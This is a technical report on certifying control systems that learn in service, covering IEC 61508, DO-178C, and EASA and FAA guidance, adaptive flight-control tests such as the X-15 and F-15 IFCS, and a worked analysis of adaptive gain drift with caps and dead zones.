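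The report's interpretation of the modification table says developers should foresee events that will call for a change, including "explicitly planned continuous changes", and write a model change protocol during safety planning. This is the closest the report comes to accommodating learning systems. Developers would do part of the impact analysis during planning, while people are still available to do it. The report does not explain how to analyse a change in advance when its content depends on data nobody has seen. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) regards how to verify machine learning in safety-critical applications as an open question even in general.

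### Revisions under way

In a 2024 presentation, *AI and Functional safety*, the Norwegian researchers Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, two of whom are active in standards committees, called IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated" on AI. They said ISO/IEC TS 22440 would follow TR 5469 and set requirements. A later European standard could then be harmonised, which would let manufacturers use it to show compliance with EU law, such as the rules for machinery. They also expected certification bodies to ask for the reports and specifications in the meantime, so TR 5469 may matter more in practice than its status suggests.

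Their own proposal keeps learning out of live operation. A monitoring component checks the AI for drift and falling performance, a human supervisor decides whether to retrain, and a separate component retrains the model offline. The new model replaces the old one only after re-verification. In their proposed life cycle for the process industry, a decision to retrain leads back to the training process or another appropriate phase, much as clause 7.8 requires. They note that existing functional safety standards do not cover the added phases for data preparation, training and monitoring.

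TS 22440 was still in development in October 2024, and a project should confirm its status before citing it as a requirement. The third edition of IEC 61508 has reached at least the draft stage. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft of the revised software part, dated 21 February 2025. According to TR 5469, both unfavourable entries in Table A.2 are under review for future editions. Lundteigen's text, revised in July 2026, still teaches the 2010 edition, and a developer planning a project now should work to that edition unless the IEC has since replaced it. If the new edition drops both entries but leaves clause 7.8 unchanged, a product that learns in service will still need someone to perform the impact analysis.

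## Checking the rules for airborne software

DO-178C has no counterpart to the AI entry in IEC 61508, and none of its objectives mentions learning. To find out whether a flight computer may learn in service, an engineer has to go through the objectives and ask what evidence a learning system could supply for each. Nobody has yet worked out how to produce that evidence for several of the objectives.

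The FAA recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to show that software is safe, so its objectives are optional in principle and an applicant can propose another method. Jacklin, a NASA engineer writing about the earlier edition, DO-178B, observed that developers generally treat the guidance as requirements because nobody has defined an alternative. DO-178C, published in 2011, came with supplements on model-based development and on formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a program can do.

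### One controller against the objectives

Wilkinson and colleagues found it extremely difficult to say how DO-178C applies to adaptive systems because the designs vary so much. They therefore chose one adaptive flight controller and worked through the standard's objectives for it in an appendix table. For each group of objectives, they recorded its purpose, why the controller made it harder to meet, and what evidence might satisfy it. They ran short of resources before finishing the table, and for some objectives they could not tell whether learning caused any special difficulty. The FAA paid for the study but does not treat its findings as policy.

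Two difficulties that arose with the fuel gauge recur throughout the appendix. The learned numbers, such as gains (which set how strongly the controller responds to an error), have infinitely many possible values, and a tester who doesn't know their current values cannot tell what output to expect.

A digital computer can store only finitely many numbers, but still too many to test every combination. Three gains stored as 32-bit numbers have 2⁹⁶ combinations, about 8 × 10²⁸. At a million tests a second, trying each one once would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ years.

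The second difficulty can be partly overcome. Wilkinson and colleagues note that their controller is deterministic once its starting conditions, including the learned values, are fully defined. An engineer can therefore load a chosen set of gains on a test rig and calculate the expected output. This gives the answer for only one learned state, so the first difficulty of covering all the others remains.

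### Tests with expected results

DO-178C requires developers to derive tests from the requirements, work out the correct results beforehand and explain any discrepancy. Some tests use normal inputs, and others use abnormal ones to check whether the software can handle them.

Suppose an aircraft's nose must settle within half a degree of the commanded angle within three seconds of a pilot's command. For a conventional controller, the tester picks an airspeed and a loading, calculates the expected response and compares it with what the controller does. For a learning controller, the tester must also pick the gains, and a pass applies only to those gains.

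Airspeed also has infinitely many possible values, but testers can cover them adequately by dividing them into equivalence classes, which are ranges where the software should behave in the same way, and running a few tests in each. This works because the engineers who wrote the software know where its behaviour changes. With learned gains, the behaviour might change anywhere, and one set could keep the aircraft steady while an almost identical set makes it oscillate. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that testing alone is probably not enough to show that the code is correct for everything the controller might learn.

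### Traceability

Developers break the system's requirements down into high-level software requirements, then low-level ones, and finally source code, recording the links at each step. A reviewer can follow these links down to check that the code implements every requirement, and back up to find code that no requirement calls for. The developers must then justify or remove that code.

In a learning controller, the links from requirements to code end at the learning procedure. A requirement to compensate for a damaged wing can be traced to the code that adjusts the gains, and that code may be correct. But the aircraft's response three months later depends on the values of the gains, and no requirement corresponds to any particular value. Wilkinson and colleagues find it equally difficult to verify that such a trace covers all the intended behaviour and that it rules out unintended behaviour.

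The developers of a frozen network can at least test the one set of weights that will fly and offer the results in place of the missing links.

### Structural coverage

Structural coverage analysis measures how much of the code the tests have run. Code that no test reaches may be unreachable or may do something undocumented. The required coverage depends on the DAL. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, in which the developer shows that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

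These measures suit conventional software because much of its behaviour lies in its branches. For example, code might sound a warning if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low, and tests either exercise that branch or miss it. A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and one input may run every line of its code. Coverage could then reach 100% after one test with one set of weights, and it would stay at 100% whatever the network learned next.

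Wilkinson and colleagues judge that structural coverage analysis cannot measure how completely a developer has verified the possible learned states. They suggest using formal proofs to check every path through the program, but say this would still not be enough for modified condition/decision coverage, the criterion a level A flight controller must meet.

### Configuration control

Configuration control is the part of DO-178C that tracks versions. The appendix has no entries for it, and Jacklin rates both the configuration management plan and its records as no harder for adaptive software than for conventional software. This is reasonable for the material a developer keeps on the ground, since a learning controller's source code and test procedures can be given version numbers in the usual way.

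DO-178C requires developers to verify the whole contents of any parameter data file, meaning a file that influences how a program behaves without changing its code. A network's weights arguably fit this description. Each update in flight would then create a new parameter file that nobody has reviewed or tested. The controller could identify each update by numbering it and storing a copy, but the update would still be unverified. Wilkinson and colleagues include the parameter data objectives among those that learning makes harder to meet.

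Their findings on the remaining objectives are mixed.

| Objective | Effect of learning in the example controller |
|---|---|
| Compatibility with the flight computer | Harder: the worst-case running time and memory use are more difficult to determine |
| Accurate algorithms | Harder: reviewers must confirm that stability survives each step from system requirement to code |
| Verifiable requirements and code | Harder: tests may not be able to cover every configuration |
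| Qualified development and verification tools | Harder for tools that generate adaptive code or simulate all of its behaviour |
| Conformance to design and coding standards | Perhaps no harder |
| Partitioning, which keeps software functions from interfering with each other | Possibly no harder |
| Producing the executable code and integrating it in the computer | No harder |

### The gaps Jacklin found

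Some developers argue that adaptive software can meet every DO-178B guideline by ordinary methods. Jacklin concedes that they could write all the documents. But DO-178B provides no measure of whether a verification plan is good enough. The FAA decides that together with a designated engineering representative, who works out the certification process with the agency. As of 2008, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace, so the first applicant would have to persuade both the agency and the representative without an earlier case to compare its plan with.

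Jacklin sorts the DO-178B guidelines into 25 topics and marks six as harder for adaptive systems. Four are the software requirements, the performance requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. The other two, the certification plan and the life-cycle data, are hard partly because of the first four and partly because engineers have no established procedures for designing and testing adaptive systems.

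The first gap is in the requirements, because everything else in DO-178C depends on them. Engineers specify a conventional controller with well-known measures such as gain margin, which is how much more strongly the controller could react before the aircraft became unstable. They have no equally clear measures for a controller whose gains keep changing. Requirements are even harder to write for a controller meant to save a damaged aircraft, because it has to handle unlimited combinations of damage and flight conditions, and nobody can list them all in advance.

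Requirements for the learning itself can also conflict. A controller that adapts quickly has to make large adjustments, and these often produce rapid oscillations, especially when the sensors are noisy. Jacklin reports that engineers usually need detailed simulations to find a workable compromise.

When the controller performs well, its errors shrink towards zero and it has little left to learn from. It may then start fitting its model of the aircraft to sensor noise. Engineers can add a small disturbance to the controls, which improves learning but makes the flight less steady, or they can switch learning off while the error is low. Jacklin considers such fixes difficult to verify by analysis.

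The other things missing are a guide to the certification process, tools for analysing whether learning is stable and settles on an answer, and measures of performance in abnormal flight. Jacklin could not tell whether this list of gaps was complete, because no adaptive system had yet gone through certification.

### The proposed remedy and what it lacked

Wilkinson and colleagues also conclude that the main problem is writing correct and complete requirements. Because DO-178C is a process for checking software against requirements that are presumed correct, they propose dealing with the learning earlier, in the design of the whole system.

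The developer would begin with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and derive from it the properties the controller must have. Each learned parameter would have to stay within a known range that engineers can verify. The requirements would also specify when adaptation may take control and what happens if a value leaves its range. The developer would write all this in mathematical form and verify it mainly by proof and simulation, and less by tests. Wilkinson and colleagues regard DO-178B as inadequate for this and rely on the supplements to DO-178C, which give analysis a larger role.

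Some of their proposals address problems that Jacklin had raised. For example, they suggest a dead band to stop the controller from learning noise, so that it learns only when the pilot's commands and the aircraft's responses are large enough to be informative.

The plan also needs two techniques that Wilkinson and colleagues described as "not known" at the time. One is a way to divide the learned states into a manageable number of equivalence classes. The other is a counterpart to structural coverage that would measure how much of the range of learned states the developer has verified. They also found gaps in the tools for showing that the final machine code meets its requirements and always finishes in time, and they recommended a trial on a real adaptive controller.

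They describe the approach as fully consistent with the existing rules, with no major change needed. They are right about the rules, but an applicant who followed the approach in 2016 could not have completed the evidence. The most promising part for a developer today is the limit on each learned parameter. If a design has only one or two such parameters with narrow ranges, ordinary equivalence classes may be enough, and the missing techniques matter much less.

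### What EASA accepts

Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) Concept Paper, published in March 2024, explicitly excludes online learning, in which a model keeps learning in operation. The paper covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or acts under their full oversight (Level 2), provided the learning is offline, "where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval".

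The Concept Paper sets out what EASA expects to ask for. It is not a binding rule, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a certification review item. Online learning is therefore left out rather than banned, although an applicant who proposes it has to agree every objective with EASA from scratch because EASA has set none.

The method that EASA proposes for frozen models shows why learning in service is excluded. Under "learning assurance", developers support the trained part of a system with evidence about the training data, the learning process, and the finished model's performance on unseen data. This evidence partly makes up for a network's lack of traceability. With learning in service, some of the training data arrives after approval, when nobody is checking whether it is correct and representative, and there is no finished model to test.

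EASA also limits how critical a frozen model can be. The limits apply to each hardware or software item in the machine learning part of a system. For air traffic systems, EASA uses separate scales where 1 is the most demanding level.

| How the model learned before approval | Aircraft: development assurance level | Air traffic: software assurance level (SWAL) | Assurance level (AL) |
|---|---|---|---|
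| Supervised learning | Not A or B | Not 1 or 2 | Not 1, 2 or 3 |
| Unsupervised learning | D only | 4 only | 5 only |

Designers can sometimes give an item a lower level than the function it serves, for example when an independent item protects against the same failure. EASA does not allow this reduction within the machine learning part, so a designer cannot use a backup to bring a level B network down to level C.

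Flight controls are usually level A. An adaptive flight controller like the one that Wilkinson and colleagues analysed would therefore be outside EASA's limits even if its makers froze it before approval. EASA says that it has little operational experience with its guidance and lacks accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives for the highest levels. The methods are even less mature for unsupervised learning. They include calculating generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data its developers used. EASA intends to revisit its limits as experience grows.

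### Reinforcement learning before release

EASA has since started turning the Concept Paper into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. The article lists planned extensions to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based techniques, and hybrid and generative AI, but none to learning in operation.

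A second notice, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) lists its new subjects as reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and Level 3 automation (in which the human user may be remote or absent). Because reinforcement learning works by trial and error, an applicant could easily take its inclusion as permission for a system to learn in flight.

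Reinforcement learning is a training method, and developers can finish using it before release. For example, they might train a program to steer an aircraft along taxiways by letting it practise a million times in a simulator, with rewards for staying on the centreline. They then fix its weights, test it and submit it for approval. The program learns nothing once it is in service. By contrast, a fuel gauge that runs back-propagation after each refuelling uses supervised learning, which Issue 02 covers, but it is excluded because it learns in service.

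Issue 02 excludes reinforcement learning through a limit on the type of learning, and online learning through a separate limit on timing. Removing the first limit does not remove the second. EASA's announcement of Issue 03 does not mention online learning, so an applicant should check the applicability section of the latest issue for the timing limit before planning around it. The same caution applies to Level 3, because a system can act without a person and still have fixed weights.

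In a paper for a September conference in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) gave national authorities some idea of the evidence it expects for AI assurance, which includes configuration control and performance monitoring. It also suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage drift after deployment. A maker with a frozen model can answer that it will monitor the model and release a new version when necessary. A maker whose product adapts to drift by itself also has to explain which configuration is under control.

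### The FAA's separate category

The FAA's roadmap differs slightly from EASA's because it gives learning AI its own category. But the roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, and applicants cannot show compliance with it as they can with DO-178C. An applicant whose system learns in service therefore still has to find a way to verify states the system has not yet reached.

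## What flight tests of learning controllers found

Flight controllers that learn have flown almost entirely on research aircraft, whose test pilots accept risks that passengers do not. One trial ended in a fatal accident. The trials are few and short, but some compared the same aircraft with and without adaptation.

### The X-15's self-adjusting gains

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. In a free flight of about 12 minutes, it could climb out of the usable atmosphere, where its control surfaces had almost no effect, and return to dense air at several times the speed of sound. No single controller gain suits both conditions. In two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. The third had the Honeywell MH-96, a controller that set its own gains.

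NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's controller adjusted itself in flight. The controller compared the aircraft's motion with an onboard model of the desired response and multiplied the difference by a gain to move the control surfaces. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, a sign that they were close to instability. It then held the gain there, lowering it whenever the oscillation exceeded a preset size. The method needed no measurements of airspeed or altitude, and the designers did not need accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics.

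The MH-96 is a borderline case of learning in service. It adjusted one damping gain in each of three axes, within fixed limits, based on the oscillations at that moment rather than on accumulated experience.

The adaptive controller flew 65 times. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flight above the atmosphere and for re-entry, where it damped out unwanted motion earlier. In denser air they gave the two systems similar ratings. The adaptive controller's gains were often wrong, though pilots usually didn't notice. Turbulence, electrical noise or frequent control inputs from the pilot pushed the gains down, and slack in the control linkages let them stay too high.

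But on two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the stable value, so even a modest command drove the actuators to their top speed. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and the pitch demand left no capacity for roll control. The large signals also masked the small oscillation that the controller used to set its gain, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

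### The accident of November 1967

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took off on the MH-96's last flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reports that a minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams said he had lost his pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft was also drifting off its heading, but ground controllers had no heading display and told him he was in good shape.

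According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the X-15 was 15 degrees off its heading at its peak of 266,000 feet, and it entered a spin at Mach 5 on the way down. It came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive, but high enough that Adams had a good chance of recovering. Seven seconds later the MH-96 controller went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The oscillation drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second and kept the controller from reducing its pitch gain as the air thickened. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the limit cycle started.

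The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and that the MH-96 then caused the break-up. Its two major recommendations, a heading display for the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo, did not concern the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the experiment, which nobody had tested for high altitude, and on the ground controllers' failure to abort the flight. They agree that oscillations induced by the MH-96 destroyed the aircraft, and think Adams would probably have prevented them by disengaging the system, as he was supposed to, when he switched to manual control.

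*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew in a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few such vehicles have flown, so this record is limited evidence of safety. At 12 minutes each, the 65 flights of the MH-96, the X-15's adaptive controller, add up to about 13 hours.

The accident also weakens the case for relying on simple bounds. The MH-96's gain had an upper limit, but a gain useful in near-vacuum caused instability in dense air. A safe limit would have had to fall as the air thickened, so the controller would have needed the air measurements its designers had hoped to do without.

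Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Orr, who worked on the later reviews, told NASA (2015) that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the pitch oscillation. His team used describing functions, a classical technique for predicting when a nonlinear system will oscillate.

### The F-15 that learned in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) project put neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 to test whether they could keep a damaged aircraft controllable. The first generation mainly estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic characteristics. Some accounts describe its network as trained beforehand and then fixed, but a NASA fact sheet describes the networks of both generations as "online learning", so the first is a doubtful example of a frozen model.

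The second generation certainly learned in flight. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* calls it "direct adaptive" because it reduced the error between the desired and actual response without identifying the cause. Pilots flew the same aircraft with learning switched off and on, which allows a cleaner comparison than the one between generations.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, explain the design. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to its commands. Each network was simply a weighted sum of its inputs, and it updated the weights 80 times a second by a rule that amounts to:

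change in weight = −*G* × (error × input + *L* × size of error × weight) × time step

*G* sets the speed of learning. The first term in the brackets reduces the error, as in back-propagation. The second term, scaled by *L*, pulls the weight back towards zero so that it does not grow without limit.

The engineers capped each of the networks' weights and set dead zones, so that a network ignored any error smaller than 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres with no failure. The learning software ran on a separate research computer, while the flight-critical computers enforced limits and ran safety monitors. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes do not report how often these protections disengaged the networks, although an assessor would need that figure to judge how much the safety of the flights depended on the protections.

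### A jammed tail surface

For the main test, the engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. A pitch command then had only half the expected effect on pitch and caused a good deal of unwanted roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), with ratings below 4 in the top class. The table gives their ratings for holding position precisely. Both pilots gave a 2 when there was no failure and no learning.

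| Position of frozen stabilator | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trim position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Normal trim position | B | 4 | Pitch 4, roll 7 |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 7 |
| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 4 |

Learning brought no consistent improvement. In pilot A's best case, the aircraft responded to pitch commands more quickly and the unwanted roll fell by about 30%. Pilot B twice encountered a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other. The engineers could trace the oscillation to particular weights. With only two pilots and few ratings, the averages mean little.

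One weight in the pitch network had grown in a way that disturbed the roll response. A weight in the roll network could have compensated if it had moved from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50, and the engineers found no apparent drawback to the larger value. It did not change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. The dead zone, a precaution like the dead band that Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, had prevented an adjustment the controller needed. A smaller dead zone would have allowed the adjustment but made the controller more sensitive to small errors. The caps on the weights may also have limited improvement, since one pitch weight reached its cap.

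Of these results, the inconsistent handling with learning on should concern an assessor most. With learning off, the three stabilator positions produced practically the same handling in this task after the initial jolt. With it on, pilot B had an oscillation at two of the positions but not the third, because the networks had settled on different weights. Engineers could explain the difference only after the flight, by freezing the recorded weights in a mathematical model.

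Another difficulty is that the pilots were learning as well as the networks. Pilot A's ratings improved from 5 to 3 with the networks' learning switched off, because the pilots learned through practice how to fly the damaged aircraft. The pilots' habit of moving the stick diagonally may also have affected what the networks learned.

### A destabilised F-15

In another test, engineers made the F-15 less stable by changing how its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the stability margins with learning off. At the mildest setting measured, the strength of the pitch control loop could have fallen by about 46% before the aircraft became unstable, compared with only about 7% at the most severe.

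The engineers switched learning on at all but the most severe setting, and the margins improved. This is better evidence for learning than the stabilator test because it relies on measured responses rather than two pilots' opinions. But the weights kept changing as the pilots manoeuvred, so the controller never settled into a final state that engineers could have examined. The controller also did not measure its own stability margin. It only reduced errors, which usually helps stability, and once the errors were small enough it could not improve the margin further.

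### A rocket controller on a fighter

In 2013 NASA tested a much simpler adaptive controller for its Space Launch System (SLS) rocket. The rocket's main controller has fixed gains, which the adaptive part multiplies by a single factor. This factor stays near 1 in ordinary flight, rises if the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude, and falls if the controls start to excite unwanted vibration. Engineers made an F/A-18 fighter pitch like the rocket and flew more than 100 trajectories, covering normal and extreme conditions. They also showed that the controller could suppress an unstable vibration in the fighter's own structure.

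NASA chose a simple algorithm that engineers could relate to classical stability margins, and says the design avoids the shortcomings of the X-15's controller. The agency also had a stronger reason to use adaptive control than airliner makers usually have. In its review of launch vehicle failures between 1990 and 2002, it found that advanced guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of those that began with some other malfunction.

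### The doubtful case of the MD-11

Ladkin counts NASA's work on the MD-11 airliner among the early successes of learning in flight. In 1989 the crew of United Airlines Flight 232 lost all the aerodynamic controls on their DC-10 and steered it with engine thrust alone. NASA then developed a system that let a pilot fly the DC-10's successor, the MD-11, in the same way, and used it to land one in August 1995. According to Ladkin, a deep neural network turned the pilot's ordinary commands into thrust commands and kept learning during the flight.

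The MD-11's landing under thrust-only control is well established, but it is doubtful that a learning network was involved. NASA's propulsion-control work is better known for conventional feedback, which compares the aircraft's flight path with the one the pilot has selected and adjusts the thrust to correct the difference, using gains that can be chosen before take-off. Unless a NASA flight report confirms that a network changed its weights on board, the MD-11 is best treated as evidence for thrust-only control and left out of the record of learning controllers.

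### Why airliners kept gain schedules

An airliner flies within a range of speeds and altitudes that its makers know in advance, and its instruments measure both continuously. Jacklin notes that engineers can check each set of gains in a schedule by simulation and flight test at the flight condition it is designed for. In the X-15 ratings, pilots clearly preferred the adaptive system only where the air was very thin, which suggests that an airliner would gain little by giving up its gain schedule for an adaptive system.

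Damage is the better argument for learning, because no schedule can cover every way an aircraft might break. Bosworth mentions an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings changed sweep without the matching transfer of fuel, which made it too unstable for its controller. A learning controller might have kept it under control. But Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that such a controller would have to learn something useful within a few seconds. Engineers can guarantee this only by making assumptions about the aircraft and the starting conditions, but a pilot may switch the learning on at any point in a flight. The controller could also settle on a poor set of weights and use them in an emergency.

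In *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, Nguyen (2018) judged that incorrect learning is worse than no learning, and cited the X-15 crash and the F-15 oscillations. He reported that half a century after the crash, no adaptive flight control software had been approved for commercial airspace. He advised developers to use as few adaptive parameters as possible and to rely on existing certification methods wherever they apply. The SLS multiplier fits that advice much better than the F-15's networks did.

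## Building a safety case for limited adaptation

Even if a product adapts only a few parameters, its safety case must include an argument that it stays safe in learned states nobody has tested. Wilkinson and colleagues set five system safety objectives for such an argument. They had one flight controller in mind, but the objectives are a usable outline for other products too.

| Objective | How a developer can meet it |
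|---|---|
| The learning is stable and settles (shown in development) | State the assumptions, limit each learned value, set a maximum settling time and prove stability within those limits |
| It stays stable and settled in operation | Limit inputs and learned values on board; monitor for instability, broken assumptions and overuse of the computer |
| The learned control acts only when appropriate | Write rules for engaging and disengaging it, based on the aircraft's health and on confidence in what it has learned |
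| Switching it on or off causes no dangerous jolt | Blend gradually from one controller to the other; let learning run in the background before it takes control |
| It does not learn noise or drift away from a good solution | Allow learning only when the signals are large enough to be informative |

Stability appears twice because a proof made during development depends on assumptions, and an onboard monitor has to check that they still hold. A controller small enough to analyse by hand shows what can go wrong without that check.

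### Proving that the gain settles

Let *x* be the amount by which a machine is off its target, and suppose that

dx/dt = ax + u

where *u* is the controller's correction. If *a* is positive, the error feeds on itself. With *a* = 1 and no correction, it grows 2.7-fold every second. The controller takes a measurement *y* of the error and applies *u* = −*ky*. Any gain *k* above *a* makes the error shrink, but the designers do not know *a* exactly, so the controller learns the gain as it runs:

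dk/dt = 10y²

The gain rises quickly while the measured error is large and levels off as the error disappears.

Suppose for now that the measurement is perfect, so that *y* = *x* and dx/dt = (*a* − *k*)*x*. The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures how far the system is from rest and that can never increase. A suitable one here is

V = x²/2 + (k − k\*)²/20

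where *k*\* is any constant greater than *a*. The controller never uses *k*\*, which exists only in the proof. The rate of change of *V* is

dV/dt = x(a − k)x + (k − k\*)x² = (a − k\*)x²

The unknown gain cancels, and because *k*\* is greater than *a*, the result is never positive. *V* therefore cannot rise above its starting value, so *x* and *k* are both bounded. Since *k* only rises, it must settle at a finite value. Its total rise is ten times the accumulated *x*², so the accumulated *x*² is also finite, and since *x* cannot change abruptly, *x* must die away to zero. *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) proves the same for every plant of this form, with a learning rate of 1 instead of 10.

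The proof shows that the gain settles, but not where. Setting *k*\* equal to *a* makes *V* exactly constant, which gives the final value:

final k = a + √(10x₀² + (k₀ − a)²)

With *a* = 1 and a starting gain of 2, an initial error of 1 leads to a final gain of about 4.3, and an initial error of 3 leads to about 10.5. Two identical machines can thus both be stable but end up with very different gains because one had a larger initial error. Nguyen pointed out that no analytical or formal method existed for verifying that learned parameters reach the correct solution within a given time. Nguyen also noted in the same slides that standard Lyapunov theory does not measure how close a system is to instability, so a developer has to establish the stability margin separately.

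### What noise does to the proof

Real sensors are noisy, and real controllers run in steps. Suppose the measurement *y* contains random noise with an average of zero and a variance of 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1), and the controller updates 100 times a second. Each update adds 0.1*y*² to the gain, which can never fall because a square is never negative. The noise in a new reading is independent of the current *x*, so the average of *y*² is the average of *x*² plus 0.01. Even if the machine sits perfectly on target, the gain rises by an average of 0.1 a second.

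The steps turn this drift into a danger. Apart from noise, each update multiplies the error by

1 + (1 − k)/100

The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so *k* must be between 1 and 201. (This treats each hundredth of a second as one straight-line step. The exact calculation, with the correction held constant between updates, gives a limit of 200.) At 0.1 a second, the gain takes about 1,990 seconds to climb from 2 to 201, so on average the controller passes its stability limit within about 33 minutes.

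The gain will probably reach the limit sooner, after roughly 16 minutes, because a high gain also feeds sensor noise back into the machine, which increases *y*². Beyond the limit, each correction overshoots by more than the last. The growing error raises the gain further, and the controller cannot reduce the gain.

The proof is correct, but it assumes a perfect measurement and continuous operation, and the product has neither. This is why Wilkinson and colleagues want developers to write down assumptions such as continuous time, and to use discrete-time models for digital systems. The drift is also hard to notice. At a gain of 100, halfway to the limit, noise moves *x* by only about 0.1, so an alarm based on the error alone would probably not go off.

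A steady push on the machine can cause the same drift even with a perfect sensor. Berger and colleagues give an example in which a disturbance approaches a constant. The error still goes to zero, but the gain grows without limit. In the general pattern Nguyen describes, the disturbance and the control signal are bounded but the learned parameter is not.

### What a cap and a dead zone each repair

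The simplest remedy is to cap the gain, but choosing a cap requires some knowledge of the machine. Suppose the designers know that *a* lies between 0 and 10, although in this machine it is 1. A cap of 20 is above every possible *a* and far below the sampled limit. The stability proof still holds, because stopping *k* at the cap can only make *V* fall faster as long as *k*\* lies below the cap. The stepped version is also safe, because for any gain from 2 to 20, each update multiplies the error in this machine by a factor between 0.81 and 0.99. A gain at the cap would have to increase tenfold before the loop became unstable.

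The cap does not stop the controller from learning noise. The gain rises from 2 to 20 within about three minutes on average and stays there, so the controller then behaves like a fixed-gain controller but has extra code. At that gain, sensor noise makes the correction jitter about ten times as much as at a gain of 2, which could wear out an actuator. If damage raised *a* to 25, the cap would keep the controller from reaching a gain that works.

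A dead zone prevents most of the false learning. The designers could allow the gain to change only when the measurement is larger than 0.5, five times the typical noise, so that ordinary noise doesn't affect it. Berger and colleagues use a gentler version in which learning starts from zero at the edge of the zone. They prove that the gain stays finite under any bounded disturbance and that the error ends up inside the zone.

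A dead zone makes the controller ignore any real error that fits inside it. This drawback has been called small because a designer can make the zone as narrow as desired, but that is less reassuring for a noisy product, where the zone has to be wider than the noise. On NASA's F-15, a dead zone blocked an adjustment that the aircraft needed.

A dead zone alone is also not enough if the noise has no strict upper limit. Normally distributed noise exceeds five times its typical size about once in 1.7 million readings, or every five hours at this rate. Each such reading adds at least 0.025 to the gain, so the gain grows by at least 45 a year.

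| Protection | What happens to the gain, from 2 |
|---|---|
| None | Passes the stability limit within about 33 minutes |
| Cap of 20 | Reaches 20 within about three minutes and stays there |
| Dead zone of 0.5 | Creeps up by at least 45 a year and eventually passes the limit |
| Both | Creeps up slowly and never exceeds 20 |

The two protections therefore belong together, because the dead zone keeps the learning meaningful and the cap limits the effects when it isn't. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) instead combines a dead zone with a learning rate that shrinks exponentially as the gain rises. Its theorem rules out unbounded drift without requiring a hard cap. A developer should still expect an assessor to prefer the cap, because anyone can check it by reading one line of code.

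Nguyen warns that such limits make a controller more robust but worse at following commands, and may not keep it stable if the machine changes substantially. An assessor might also ask why the product needs to learn at all, since a fixed gain of 20 would be stable for every *a* from 0 to 10. The answer is that learning gives a quieter controller. The fixed gain is still useful as a fallback.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

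A run-time monitor is a separately verified function that watches a less trusted one and switches to a safe fallback when limits are crossed. The best-known example is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, highly trusted controller protects a complex one that performs better. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and quotes the computer scientist Lui Sha's description of it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

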